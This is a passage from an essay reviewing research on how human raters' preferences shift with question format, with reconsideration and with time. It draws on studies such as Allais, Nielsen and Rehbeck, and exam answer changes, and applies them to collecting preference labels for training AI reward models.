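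Only about a quarter of the pairs on which two annotators strongly disagreed in one format were also contested in the other. A developer who used disagreement between raters to decide which comparisons to reopen would get a largely different list after changing the format.

The experiment lacks a group that did the same task twice. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time with no change of format, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the gap between 60% and 100%. With the bets, the direction of the reversals revealed the mechanism, but the counts of opposite verdicts here don't show whether the format favours a particular kind of response.

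In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) examined which way preferences reverse, though in AI judges rather than people. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, rewrote the other to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and asked again. Judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the two, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each separately. In another test, judges assessed only how well responses followed formatting instructions, and the responses did so equally well. Judges that scored the responses separately gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while judges that compared them called a tie at most about 7% of the time.

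Human raters may not behave like these judges. If they do, comparing responses would help them notice a missing kidney warning but also make them more easily swayed by a confident tone. Tone affects separate scores less, perhaps partly because those scores are less sensitive to differences of any kind. Asking in both formats and treating one answer as the correction doesn't solve this problem. Here too, it is better for a developer to ask about accuracy and tone separately.

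### When the rater learns what to look for

A rater's standard can also move while the question stays the same. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test. A rater who knows nothing about the test will rate them about equally, but one who knows that the average is 600 will call the first good and the second bad. The gap will also seem larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

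New raters know little about the range of responses and learn it as they work. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. A rater's 4 out of 5 on the first morning may therefore mean something different from a 4 a week later. This affects side-by-side comparisons less, since the rater can judge each response against the other, but the rater must still decide how heavily to weigh a missing warning against a pleasant tone.

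Todd Kulesza and colleagues named this kind of change concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). A labeller's idea of a category develops as they meet examples they hadn't thought about. When people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, only about 81% of their labels matched, though some of the mismatch is surely noise. To address this, the team built an interface that let people sort items into their own groups within "yes", "no" and "could be", then move items later as their idea of the category became clearer. People labelled more consistently when they used it.

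Shreya Shankar and colleagues found something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which nine industry practitioners graded AI outputs with a tool that helped them write automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which the team called criteria drift. Some of the criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete set in advance. The annotators who moved from "liking" to "labeling" may have gone through the same process.

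A shift in the rater's standard is the strongest ordinary reason to reopen early labels. For example, a rater might judge a few dozen medical comparisons before noticing that the friendlier replies tend to leave out drug interactions, and from then on reject any reply that omits them. This rater can say what changed and roughly when, and can name the comparisons it affects, while a rater who simply feels different about a pair on another day can't do any of these.

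Leaving the early labels alone also does some damage, because it makes the rater look undecided about something they had settled. Suppose a rater repeatedly compares a friendly reply with one that contains a needed warning. The 30% of comparisons made before the change favour the friendly reply, and the other 70% favour the warning. A reward model that fits this mixture would give the friendly reply a 30% chance of winning, which is a score gap of only 0.85 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the rater relabelled the early comparisons and only 5% of all the labels were still wrong, the gap would be close to 3.

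Instead of asking raters to revise their judgments, developers could rewrite the instructions and throw away the first batch. They already expect to discard a larger share of early comparisons, new instructions reach every rater at once, and nobody has to defend or disown an old answer. This is probably the right choice for a small pilot batch.

Discarding the comparisons and starting again gets expensive when the change affects few of them or comes late. At 50 cents a comparison, replacing a batch of 500 costs $250, while reviewing the 60 affected ones costs about $30 if the rater takes as long over each as the first time. The developer has to find those 60, which is much easier if raters wrote down their reasons. Criteria drift is also a problem for restarting, because the second batch will bring up cases that the new instructions don't cover either.

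If raters reopen early comparisons and revise them to fit their own standards, each may become more consistent while agreeing less with the others. A rater may also learn something the developer doesn't want, such as impatience with warnings of any length. It makes sense for raters to propose new rules and for the developer to accept or reject them. When the developer accepts a rule, the instructions should be updated at the same time as all raters apply the rule to the early comparisons it covers.

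### Telling the two causes apart

Suppose a rater now gives a different answer from the one on file. Besides hidden repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend varying the wording of equivalent items to check whether the phrasing matters. Doing both on the same early comparisons can separate the likely causes, because they predict different results:

| Cause of the change | Same question as before | Question in another form | Which pairs change |
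|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Some answers change, in both directions | About as many change | Mostly close calls |
| The question | The first answer comes back | The answer changes with the form | Pairs where each form highlights a different feature |
| A new standard | The new answer stays | The new answer mostly stays | Pairs the new rule covers, mostly in one direction |

A developer could take 200 comparisons from a rater's first week and present them again two weeks later with the old answers hidden. A random 100 would appear as comparisons again, while the rater would score each reply separately in the other 100. If 10% of the verdicts change in the first group and 30% in the second, the form of the question accounts for most of the changes in the second group. If about 30% change in both groups and nearly all of them move toward replies with safety warnings, the rater has probably adopted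 a new standard. With groups of this size, a difference between them of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be chance. The developer should also set ties aside, since separate scores can produce ties that a forced choice doesn't allow.

People are good at inventing reasons for an answer they have already changed, so the rater should write down any new rule before judging the pairs again. A second rater can then apply the rule to the same 200 pairs without seeing anyone's answers. The rule explains the changes if it identifies the comparisons that changed and few of the others. If it does no better than guessing, the developer shouldn't rewrite old labels because of it.

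A rater may follow a real rule that is still a bad one. A pharmacist can confirm that a warning about ibuprofen and blood pressure medicine belongs in the answer, which shows that the rater's new standard is better than the old one. There is no similar way to check whether a rater who has come to prefer shorter jokes now has a better standard.

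## Do people correct their choices when shown an inconsistency?

When Lichtenstein and Slovic urged students to reconsider their bets and prices, the students looked at each question separately and most of the conflicts remained. Other researchers have shown people the conflict directly, by putting two inconsistent answers, or an answer and a rule it breaks, on the same screen and letting them change either one. People often change something, but researchers disagree about how many of these changes correct mistakes. These experiments also involve gambles rather than AI responses.

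### Savage's error

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais posed a problem to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was working out a set of rules for rational choice. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on which gamble the player has chosen:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
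| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people take the certain $500,000 when choosing between Gambles 1 and 2, but many of the same people take the chance of $2.5 million when choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage made both choices. Together, these choices violate the independence rule, which holds that an outcome shared by both options should not affect the decision. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same under either gamble. On the remaining 11 tickets, both pairs offer the same choice: $500,000 on all 11, or $2.5 million on ten and nothing on the other.

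After seeing this, Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable. One defence of them is that they take regret into account. Someone who turns down a certain $500,000 and then draws ticket 1 knows exactly what they gave up, whereas someone who draws it after choosing Gamble 4 was always likely to win nothing.

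In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people hypothetical problems of this kind, showed them an argument for the answers they hadn't given, and asked again. Few people changed their choices. In a second experiment, which Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball describe in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the independence rule as more convincing, but most of them followed the rule in the Allais problem.

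### Accepting a rule, then breaking it

People might give in to a researcher's argument because of the researcher's authority, without being persuaded. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead confronted people with rules they had already accepted. The main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants decided which rules the experimenters could use to choose for them. Each rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, meaning gambles with fixed prizes and chances. One rule, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If that decision came up for payment, the experimenters paid out on A if the participant had accepted the rule, and let the participant choose if they had rejected it. Participants accepted the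 six standard rules about 85% of the time.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because similar ones had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. People who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant cases, and people who had rejected it broke it in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it, and sincerely agreeing with guidelines may not help raters follow them either.

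In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. One example screen involved the rule that removing a third option shouldn't change which of the other two is better. The black lottery offered a 20% chance of $10, the gray one a 40% chance of $6, and the white one a 20% chance of $7. The participant had picked black from all three but gray over black when white was missing. White offers the same chance as black of a smaller prize, so it is hard to see why its absence should matter.

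The participant could drop the rule, change either choice, combine these changes, or change nothing. The on-screen text explained which option the rule implied, without calling anything a mistake. Any answer, original or revised, could determine the participant's pay, so a careless revision might cost them money.

People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations and dropped the rule in 13%. They left 37% unresolved. The rates varied a great deal between rules:

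| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing a third option changes nothing between the other two | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing one shared outcome with another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
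| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both sides or made a change that still left a conflict. Dominance accounted for 194 of the 468 violations, which lowers the overall figure. If every rule were weighted equally, the share of violations in which people changed their choices would be about 57%.

The top row is the closest match to rating AI outputs. A rater who sees that they chose reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday would probably want to settle on one. The percentages don't show whether people settled on their first answer or their second, which a developer would most like to know.

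Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that a choice was a mistake if the person later changed it to fit a rule they still accepted. They suspect that tiredness explains some of the conflicts between choices and accepted rules that people left unresolved. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise under a given rule and 40% at their last, though the difference could be due to chance. In a variant where rejecting a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Raters who have judged comparisons all day may well leave conflicts alone because they are tired too.

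### Rules that nobody should want

Participants may also change an answer because they think the researcher wants them to, an effect called experimenter demand. To measure it, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed the six standard rules with six "control" rules that prescribed the opposite. For instance, the control version of transitivity was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. They also added six meaningless rules about unrelated lotteries, which made the pairing harder to notice.

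Participants who agreed with everything, or wanted to avoid making decisions, would have accepted the control rules too, but people accepted these rules only 11% of the time. When their choices broke a control rule they had accepted, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to obey it in 20%. These results clearly differ from those for the standard rules, but 20% is still a lot for rules that the researchers designed to be unappealing.

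A follow-up with 500 people recruited online gave a less favorable result. It tested only the independence rule and its opposite, and people changed their choices to fit the rule they had broken in 31% of cases, whichever rule it was. The online revisions therefore don't show that people found the independence rule, which Savage believed he had broken by mistake, more compelling than its opposite.

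Participants also took a test of how well they resist tempting wrong answers. When the independence rule conflicted with their choices, those with below-average scores changed the choices 36% of the time and dropped the rule 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). This weakens the case for treating a change towards the rule as a sign of insight. One possible explanation is that people who are unsure of their choices welcome a rule to help them decide. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all.

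Rating guidelines may well create stronger demand effects than the rules in these experiments, because they come from the organisation that pays the raters. A rater who sees the message "your choice of A conflicts with guideline 4" has an obvious reason to switch to B. If the developer wants to learn whether the guideline is wrong, the rater also needs a way to reject it or claim an exception for this pair.

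### Reopening answers that don't conflict

Benjamin and colleagues tried to reduce demand effects by never stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investment plans, and presented the same plans in seven ways. One screen showed a risky plan in two stages, with one 50% chance followed by another, and a different screen showed it as a single step with a 25% chance. The share of participants who chose one plan was 25% in the two-stage version and 43% in the single-step version.

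Participants then saw pairs of their own answers side by side and said whether it made sense for the answers to differ. If they thought the answers should match, they chose which one to keep, but they could still change their minds and leave both as they were, or reverse both.

About half of these pairs contained no conflict. Reopening them served as a control, measuring how often people change an answer merely because somebody asks about it. The 237 students who came to both sessions, two to four weeks apart, revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9% of the consistent ones. Participants in the kidney study used the "go back" button about as rarely, so people seldom change an answer they can see when nothing appears to be wrong with it.

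The placebo rules out the explanation that people change answers whenever they get the chance. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because people shown a consistent pair of answers have nothing to fix. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have added to this pressure, since it told participants they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. They recommend "and" for future studies. They also suggest giving matching labels to options that are really different. If people then changed their answers to make the labels match, they would be reacting to the appearance of a conflict.

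When asked why they had revised an answer, participants said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. They said in only 1% of cases that they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people who feel pressure to please experimenters may not notice or admit it.

A developer could use placebo reopenings with raters. Suppose a rater has agreed that a reply without a needed safety warning should lose. The developer reopens 100 comparisons in which the rater's choice broke this rule and 100 in which it didn't, with the same neutral wording for both. If the rater changes 45 choices in the first group and 2 in the second, the conflict with the rule explains nearly all of the changes in the first group. If the rater changes 45 and 30, most of those changes come from the request to look again. To find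 out how often raters would change a choice to satisfy any rule at all, the developer would need something like the control rules, for example a suggestion that the reply with more paragraphs should win.

### Fewer conflicts, with one exception

In each session, participants had two rounds to reconsider inconsistent pairs. Over both sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that people showed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. A typical participant went from six inconsistencies to two during the first session and finished the second with one.

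Some of the improvement wore off between sessions, but people still had fewer inconsistencies at the start of the second session than at the start of the first. Memory of particular answers probably doesn't explain this, because people who faced different sums of money the second time showed the same pattern. They had apparently learned to take more care over consistency in general.

Reconsideration didn't reduce violations of one principle, which says that a person's choice between a safe and a risky investment at 50 shouldn't depend on whether they had to turn down a safe plan at 35 to get there. Participants violated it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. A person who has given up a safe plan may feel differently about a later risk, and some participants may have considered that a good reason to answer differently. But Benjamin and colleagues found no consistent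 direction in these answers, with about as many people taking more risk after turning down the safe plan as taking less.

Participants' answers had no effect on their actual retirement savings. That is a weakness for predicting how people invest, but it makes the experiment more like rating AI outputs, where a rater who picks the friendly reply about ibuprofen, for example, won't be the one who takes the tablets.

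Choices can also become more consistent without anyone pointing out a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues report that Breig and Feldman, in *Revealing Risky Mistakes through Revisions*, had people make 25 risky choices twice and then revise some of those choices. An index of how well the choices fitted the standard theory of choice under risk rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to the maximum of 1. Because the participants had seen neither a rule nor a conflict, they had less reason to guess what the experimenters wanted. The increase would probably have been larger if they could have revised all their choices.

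### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They kept the three stages but removed the control rules, whose presence may have made the standard rules look better by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let people revise all their choices under a rule together, whether or not any of those choices broke it. They also presented the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret.

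In one of their problems, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 a 38% chance, so anyone who follows the dominance rule should choose lottery 1. But if the number falls in the last column, a person who chose lottery 1 gets nothing and can see that lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who hates that regret might knowingly choose lottery 2.

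The main analysis covered 237 participants and four rules, or 948 person-rule pairs. In 59% of these pairs, the person never broke the rule. Another 16% were too ambiguous to classify, for instance because the person ended up both accepting the rule and breaking it. The remaining 25% were clear violations, and Herweg and colleagues classify about 70% of these as intentional, meaning that the person was still breaking the rule at the end and had either dropped it or never accepted it. They classify a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it.

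"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. In about 71% of them, the participant's view of the rule was the same at the end as at the beginning. If a participant rejected the rule at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the revision stage without changing anything, they would count as having broken it on purpose, even if they were just tired.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They reproduced the original results with the original code. But when they gave people more equal weight and analyzed each rule separately, people corrected violations of the standard rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule about removing a third option.

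For the other four, the reanalysis doesn't rule out that people see a mistake. Few participants had accepted the opposite rules, so some of the comparisons rest on a handful of cases. For example, the original experiment recorded only seven violations of the control version of the repeated-question rule.

The team then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing a third option. Participants who had broken the standard rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms that the rule has some appeal in itself, but the rates are far below the 71% and 17% calculated the same way from the original laboratory data. Just over half of the online participants also accepted the opposite rule at the start, compared with 12% in the laboratory, so many of them may not have understood it or paid much attention.

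### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the studies counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted a rule before breaking it. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had rejected the rule from the start, who are naturally less likely to regard a violation as a mistake. When Herweg and colleagues left these people out, the share of violations classed as intentional fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

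A developer can reasonably count all raters or only those who agree with a guideline, depending on what it wants to know. To learn whether raters who agree with the guideline apply it properly, it should count only them. But that count would greatly overstate support for the guideline itself, because it leaves out everyone who rejected it.

The difficulty of the rule probably matters too. Transitivity and the rule about a third option involve simple lotteries, while the independence and dominance rules in the original experiment involved mixtures of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when they see it explained. They also suggest that people may reject the independence rule itself. Explaining a rule more clearly would help a rater who is confused by it, but not one who rejects it.

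Another possibility is that people revise less when they can see a good reason to break the rule. Benjamin and colleagues argue that people can be seduced by a simple rule when nothing on the screen reminds them why they might want an exception. Slovic and Tversky supplied such reasons in words, and the German experiment showed possible regrets in the lotteries. The evidence for this is mixed. When Herweg and colleagues gave 112 other people a plain list of prizes and chances that hid the possible regrets, the intentional share stayed between 71% and 87% for the three rules they could compare.

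Slovic and Tversky pointed out that the more an experimenter does to make people understand a rule, the more clearly people see which answer the experimenter favours. A rater who sees only their two answers may not grasp why they conflict, while one who reads a full explanation may simply comply. There may be no design that avoids both problems entirely.

### Consistent and still wrong

Even if every revision were sincere, the answers could become more consistent without becoming more accurate, because a conflict between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. Savage, for example, could also have resolved his conflict by giving up the certain $500,000 and choosing Gamble 2.

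Suppose three responses to a prompt are, from best to worst, X, Y and Z. A rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so two of the three judgments are right. Reversing any one of them removes the contradiction, but all three are right only if the rater reverses the last one, and reversing either of the others leaves only one right. A rater who picked at random which judgment to reverse would become consistent, but their average accuracy would fall from 67% to 56%. To improve their average accuracy, they would have to find the wrong judgment more than half the time.

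A wrong repair also does more damage in training than the original contradiction. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the three contradictory judgments alone would give X, Y and Z equal scores. After a wrong repair, it would rank either the best response last or the worst one first.

Some rating formats make contradictions impossible. InstructGPT's raters ranked several responses at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the rater gives it little thought. A developer who rewarded raters for consistency would also reward fixed habits, such as always choosing the friendlier reply.

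Benjamin and colleagues looked for evidence that their participants were moving towards stable choices. They assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want after full reflection, but say they haven't validated this. If the assumption is right, a person's revised answers from the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, should match more often than the unrevised ones. They did, but only slightly. Agreement was 68.1% for unrevised answers and 72.2% for revised ones, or 72.5% and 77.7% among people who faced the same sums of money both times. Inconsistencies fell by more than 60%, but disagreements between a person's two sessions fell by only about 13%, or 19% when the sums were the same.

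Of the rules in these experiments, dominance comes closest to having a right answer because, regret aside, it is hard to defend choosing a lottery that offers worse chances at the same prizes. In the original experiment, 90% of participants accepted dominance, more than any other rule. Yet when people saw that they had broken it, they corrected their choices only 29% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the six rules.

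The display format had a much larger effect. In the German experiment, 52% of participants broke the dominance rule at least once when the display matched prizes to the numbers drawn. When the researchers instead listed each lottery's prizes in order with their chances, nobody broke it. Such lists don't always prevent violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck used the same kind of list with trickier lotteries, and 85% of the people who had accepted the rule still broke it. Still, for the ibuprofen pair, displaying the kidney warning prominently may help more than asking raters afterwards whether they meant to ignore it.

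## Does more time to think improve a judgment?

Raters can also reconsider by taking longer or coming back later, even if they see no conflict between their answers. Whether this helps depends on what they are judging. Extra thought makes answers to factual questions slightly more accurate, mainly because people tend to change the answers they have reason to doubt. It rarely changes moral judgments, and it can make judgments of taste worse.

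### Changed exam answers

Exams are a good place to measure whether reconsidering an answer improves it, because they have an answer key. About three in four students believe that changing answers lowers their score. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, tried to explain why this belief persists when nearly all the evidence contradicts it. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that coders checked the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The net gain was about half a mark per student.

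Most of the gain probably comes from the students choosing which answers to change. A rater who errs at random and judges every pair again will correct as many answers as they make wrong. The students corrected twice as many as they made wrong, so they must have had some sense of which answers were wrong. If raters achieved the same ratio when comparing two replies, only a third of the first answers they changed would have been right, compared with half if they had guessed.

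The gain is smaller in a professional exam. Ouyang, Harik and colleagues analysed answer changes by 27,830 candidates for a US medical licence in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (2019). In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate went back to 16 questions and kept 91% of those answers. Candidates changed about 1.4 answers per block, with roughly three changes from wrong to right for every two from right to wrong. The net gain was about one correct answer every five blocks. These figures exclude changes made before a candidate moved on to another question, so they leave out most corrections of accidental clicks.

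Stronger candidates made 1.58 helpful changes for each harmful one, compared with 1.28 among those who failed. Longer reconsideration wasn't associated with better changes. Adjusted for question difficulty and candidate ability, the time spent was 44 seconds on changes from wrong to right, 46 on right to wrong, and 50 on one wrong answer to another. A developer would probably be mistaken to treat a long second look as a sign of a good revision.

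Raters may also use a revise button less than they should. Kruger and colleagues argue that people regret changing a right answer to a wrong one more than they regret keeping a wrong one, so they remember the bad changes better. Telling people about the exam findings may not fix this. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* cites two studies in which such advice made no relevant difference to how much students changed or gained, and one from 1982 in which advised students changed more answers and benefited.

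When a rater compares two replies about whether ibuprofen can interfere with blood pressure medicine, a second look may well help them recall an interaction they half remember. More time with the replies won't help much if they have never heard of it, because they need a reference book.

### Second guesses

People who guess a number can also combine their first and second attempts. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. The researchers then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 611 students after publishing their plan in advance. The table shows the average squared error, so lower numbers are better:

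| Experiment | Delay | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was worse than the first in every row, even after three weeks. This is partly because people had to give a different number, so they couldn't repeat a good first guess. Averaging the two guesses still improved the data, but replacing the first with the second would have made it worse.

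Averaging two guesses can reduce error because the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. Suppose the true figure is 32% and someone guesses 20% and then 50%. The squared errors are 144 and 324, with a mean of 234. The gap is 30, and a quarter of its square is 225, so the average guess of 35% has a squared error of 9. Averaging removes more error when the guesses are further apart, unless the second guess is bad enough to cancel the benefit.

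Vul and Pashler's best-known result was that waiting helps. Averaging two guesses improved on the first by 47 points when the second came immediately and by 95 when it came three weeks later. In Steegen and colleagues' replication, the gains were 48 and 50. The margin of error on that difference is about 27 points, so an advantage as large as the original one is unlikely. In both experiments, the guesses were further apart after three weeks, as the theory predicts. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which cancelled the benefit. Steegen and colleagues found a larger gain after the delay when they compared the average with the second guess instead, but they hadn't planned that test.

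Averaging a person's two guesses sometimes barely improves accuracy. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that when the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers to estimate a distance twice, their first guesses were off by 918 km on average, their second by 967 km and the average of the two by 916 km. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* reports that drawing attention to the process can also cancel the gain from averaging.

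*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) notes that averaging two guesses from one person also helps less than averaging guesses from two people. A developer who can afford one more judgment on a factual question should therefore usually ask a second rater. Asking the same person again makes more sense when the developer wants to know that person's own view.

Averaging a rater's earlier and later judgments carries over to AI feedback best when raters give scores. If a rater scores a pair of replies at +2 in favour of reply A and three weeks later at −1, the average is +0.5, a weak preference for A. If the rater had only clicked on the better reply each time, the two opposite choices would average to a tie.

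### Answering fast and then slowly

Psychologists use the two-response method to find out what people would say with no time to think, which delayed guesses and exam revisions don't show. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline and while memorising something else. They then see the same problem again and can take as long as they like.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used this method in four experiments on reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. In one type of problem, a study includes 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and "Person L" is funny. Being funny suggests a clown, but the numbers make an accountant far more likely. In the other, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" don't prove that roses are flowers, though the conclusion is true. In the stricter experiments,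 people had three seconds to answer, had to remember a pattern of four dots, or both.

Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to the tempting problems changed as follows:

| First and final answer | Accountants and clowns | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

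After reflection, people gave the same answer in about 87% of cases for the first type and 90% for the second. When people changed their answers, they more often improved, as in the exams, but accuracy rose only from about 33% to 40% for the first type and from 46% to 48% for the second. Most people who ended up right had been right from the start. On similar problems without a tempting wrong answer, they were right both times in 91% of cases for the first type and 73% for the second, so they weren't just guessing.

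People who changed an answer had been less confident in it and spent longer on the second attempt. A developer could therefore learn something by asking raters how sure they are. *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, published in The Conversation, describes its author's experiment in which students marked each exam answer as "guess" or "known". On the questions that caused the most uncertainty, the first answer was wrong more than half the time.

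The method may understate the effect of thinking. Participants see the same problem again just after answering it, and some may repeat their first answer to be consistent or to finish sooner. The method could also miss some early thinking. De Neys (2023) acknowledges in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that nobody can prove that people did no deliberate reasoning within the three seconds.

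Experiments that limit thinking in one group but not another avoid the first problem. De Neys cites one of the largest, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such limits reduced accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. This suggests that raters should have enough time before their first answer, whether or not they can revise it later.

A more recent experiment comes closer to comparing two replies. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose the better of two stocks 60 times, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was on the screen. They told one group to decide spontaneously and the other to take their time. The slower group's choices were closer to the statistically best ones. But the same model of how people combine evidence fitted most participants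 in both groups, so the slower group apparently used the same method as the faster one, rather than a more logical one, and may have made fewer mistakes with it.

More deliberate methods can also introduce errors. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) describes a study by Beilock and DeCaro in which people decided whether calculations such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. When a shortcut based on even numbers gave the right answer, people who scored lower on tests of cognitive capacity did better. Higher scorers more often worked through every step and risked making mistakes.

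### Judgments of harm

Bago and De Neys also gave the two-response test to people facing moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several others. In the vast majority of cases, people who accepted the sacrifice in the end had already done so in their first answer, according to De Neys's 2020 paper. This finding goes against many psychologists' assumption that people instinctively refuse the sacrifice and accept it only after thinking it over. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, by Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, reaches a similar conclusion about money games from seven studies.

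Moral dilemmas have no established correct answers, so researchers can only study how reflection changes people's judgments, and they disagree. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) links reasoning to saving the greater number. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences.

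The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict. Gouiran and Cova cite evidence that reflective thinkers are more likely to call the sacrifice permissible, but no more likely to recommend it. They suggest that reflective people are more lenient about what others may do. In AI feedback, extra thought could therefore have different effects on the same raters' answers to "is this reply acceptable?" and "is this the reply the assistant should give?"

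Raters who judge whether an AI response is harmful are usually answering both a factual question and a question of values. For example, they may have to estimate how likely ibuprofen is to damage someone's kidneys, which they will do better with time to check. They also have to decide how much risk justifies a longer and less pleasant reply. Most raters would probably give the same answer to that second question a minute later, and if they didn't, the change alone wouldn't show which answer was better.

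### Quick choices and decoys

Time has a clearer effect when something irrelevant makes one option look good. Suppose a driver compares two offers of petrol, 2 litres for €2.80 and 3 litres for €3.99. The second is cheaper per litre, but seeing that takes some arithmetic. A third offer, 2 litres for €3.20, is plainly worse than the first, but it makes the first look like a bargain. Researchers call the third offer a decoy and its influence the attraction effect.

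Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, measured this pull second by second. Participants looked at offers like these for 20 seconds and could change their choice as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random, and their selection at that moment determined their pay. If they had selected nothing, the computer chose for them. This gave them a reason to choose quickly and then improve their choice.

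In the first experiment, with 111 people, the offer favoured by the decoy gained a lead of about 25 percentage points over its real competitor, but that lead then fell almost to zero. People made their first click after about five seconds and their second about four seconds later. Most of the decline came from people revising their choices, and some from careful people who chose later and were less affected by the decoy. In the second experiment, 198 older and slightly less educated participants showed the same pattern, but about a third of the peak lead remained at the end.

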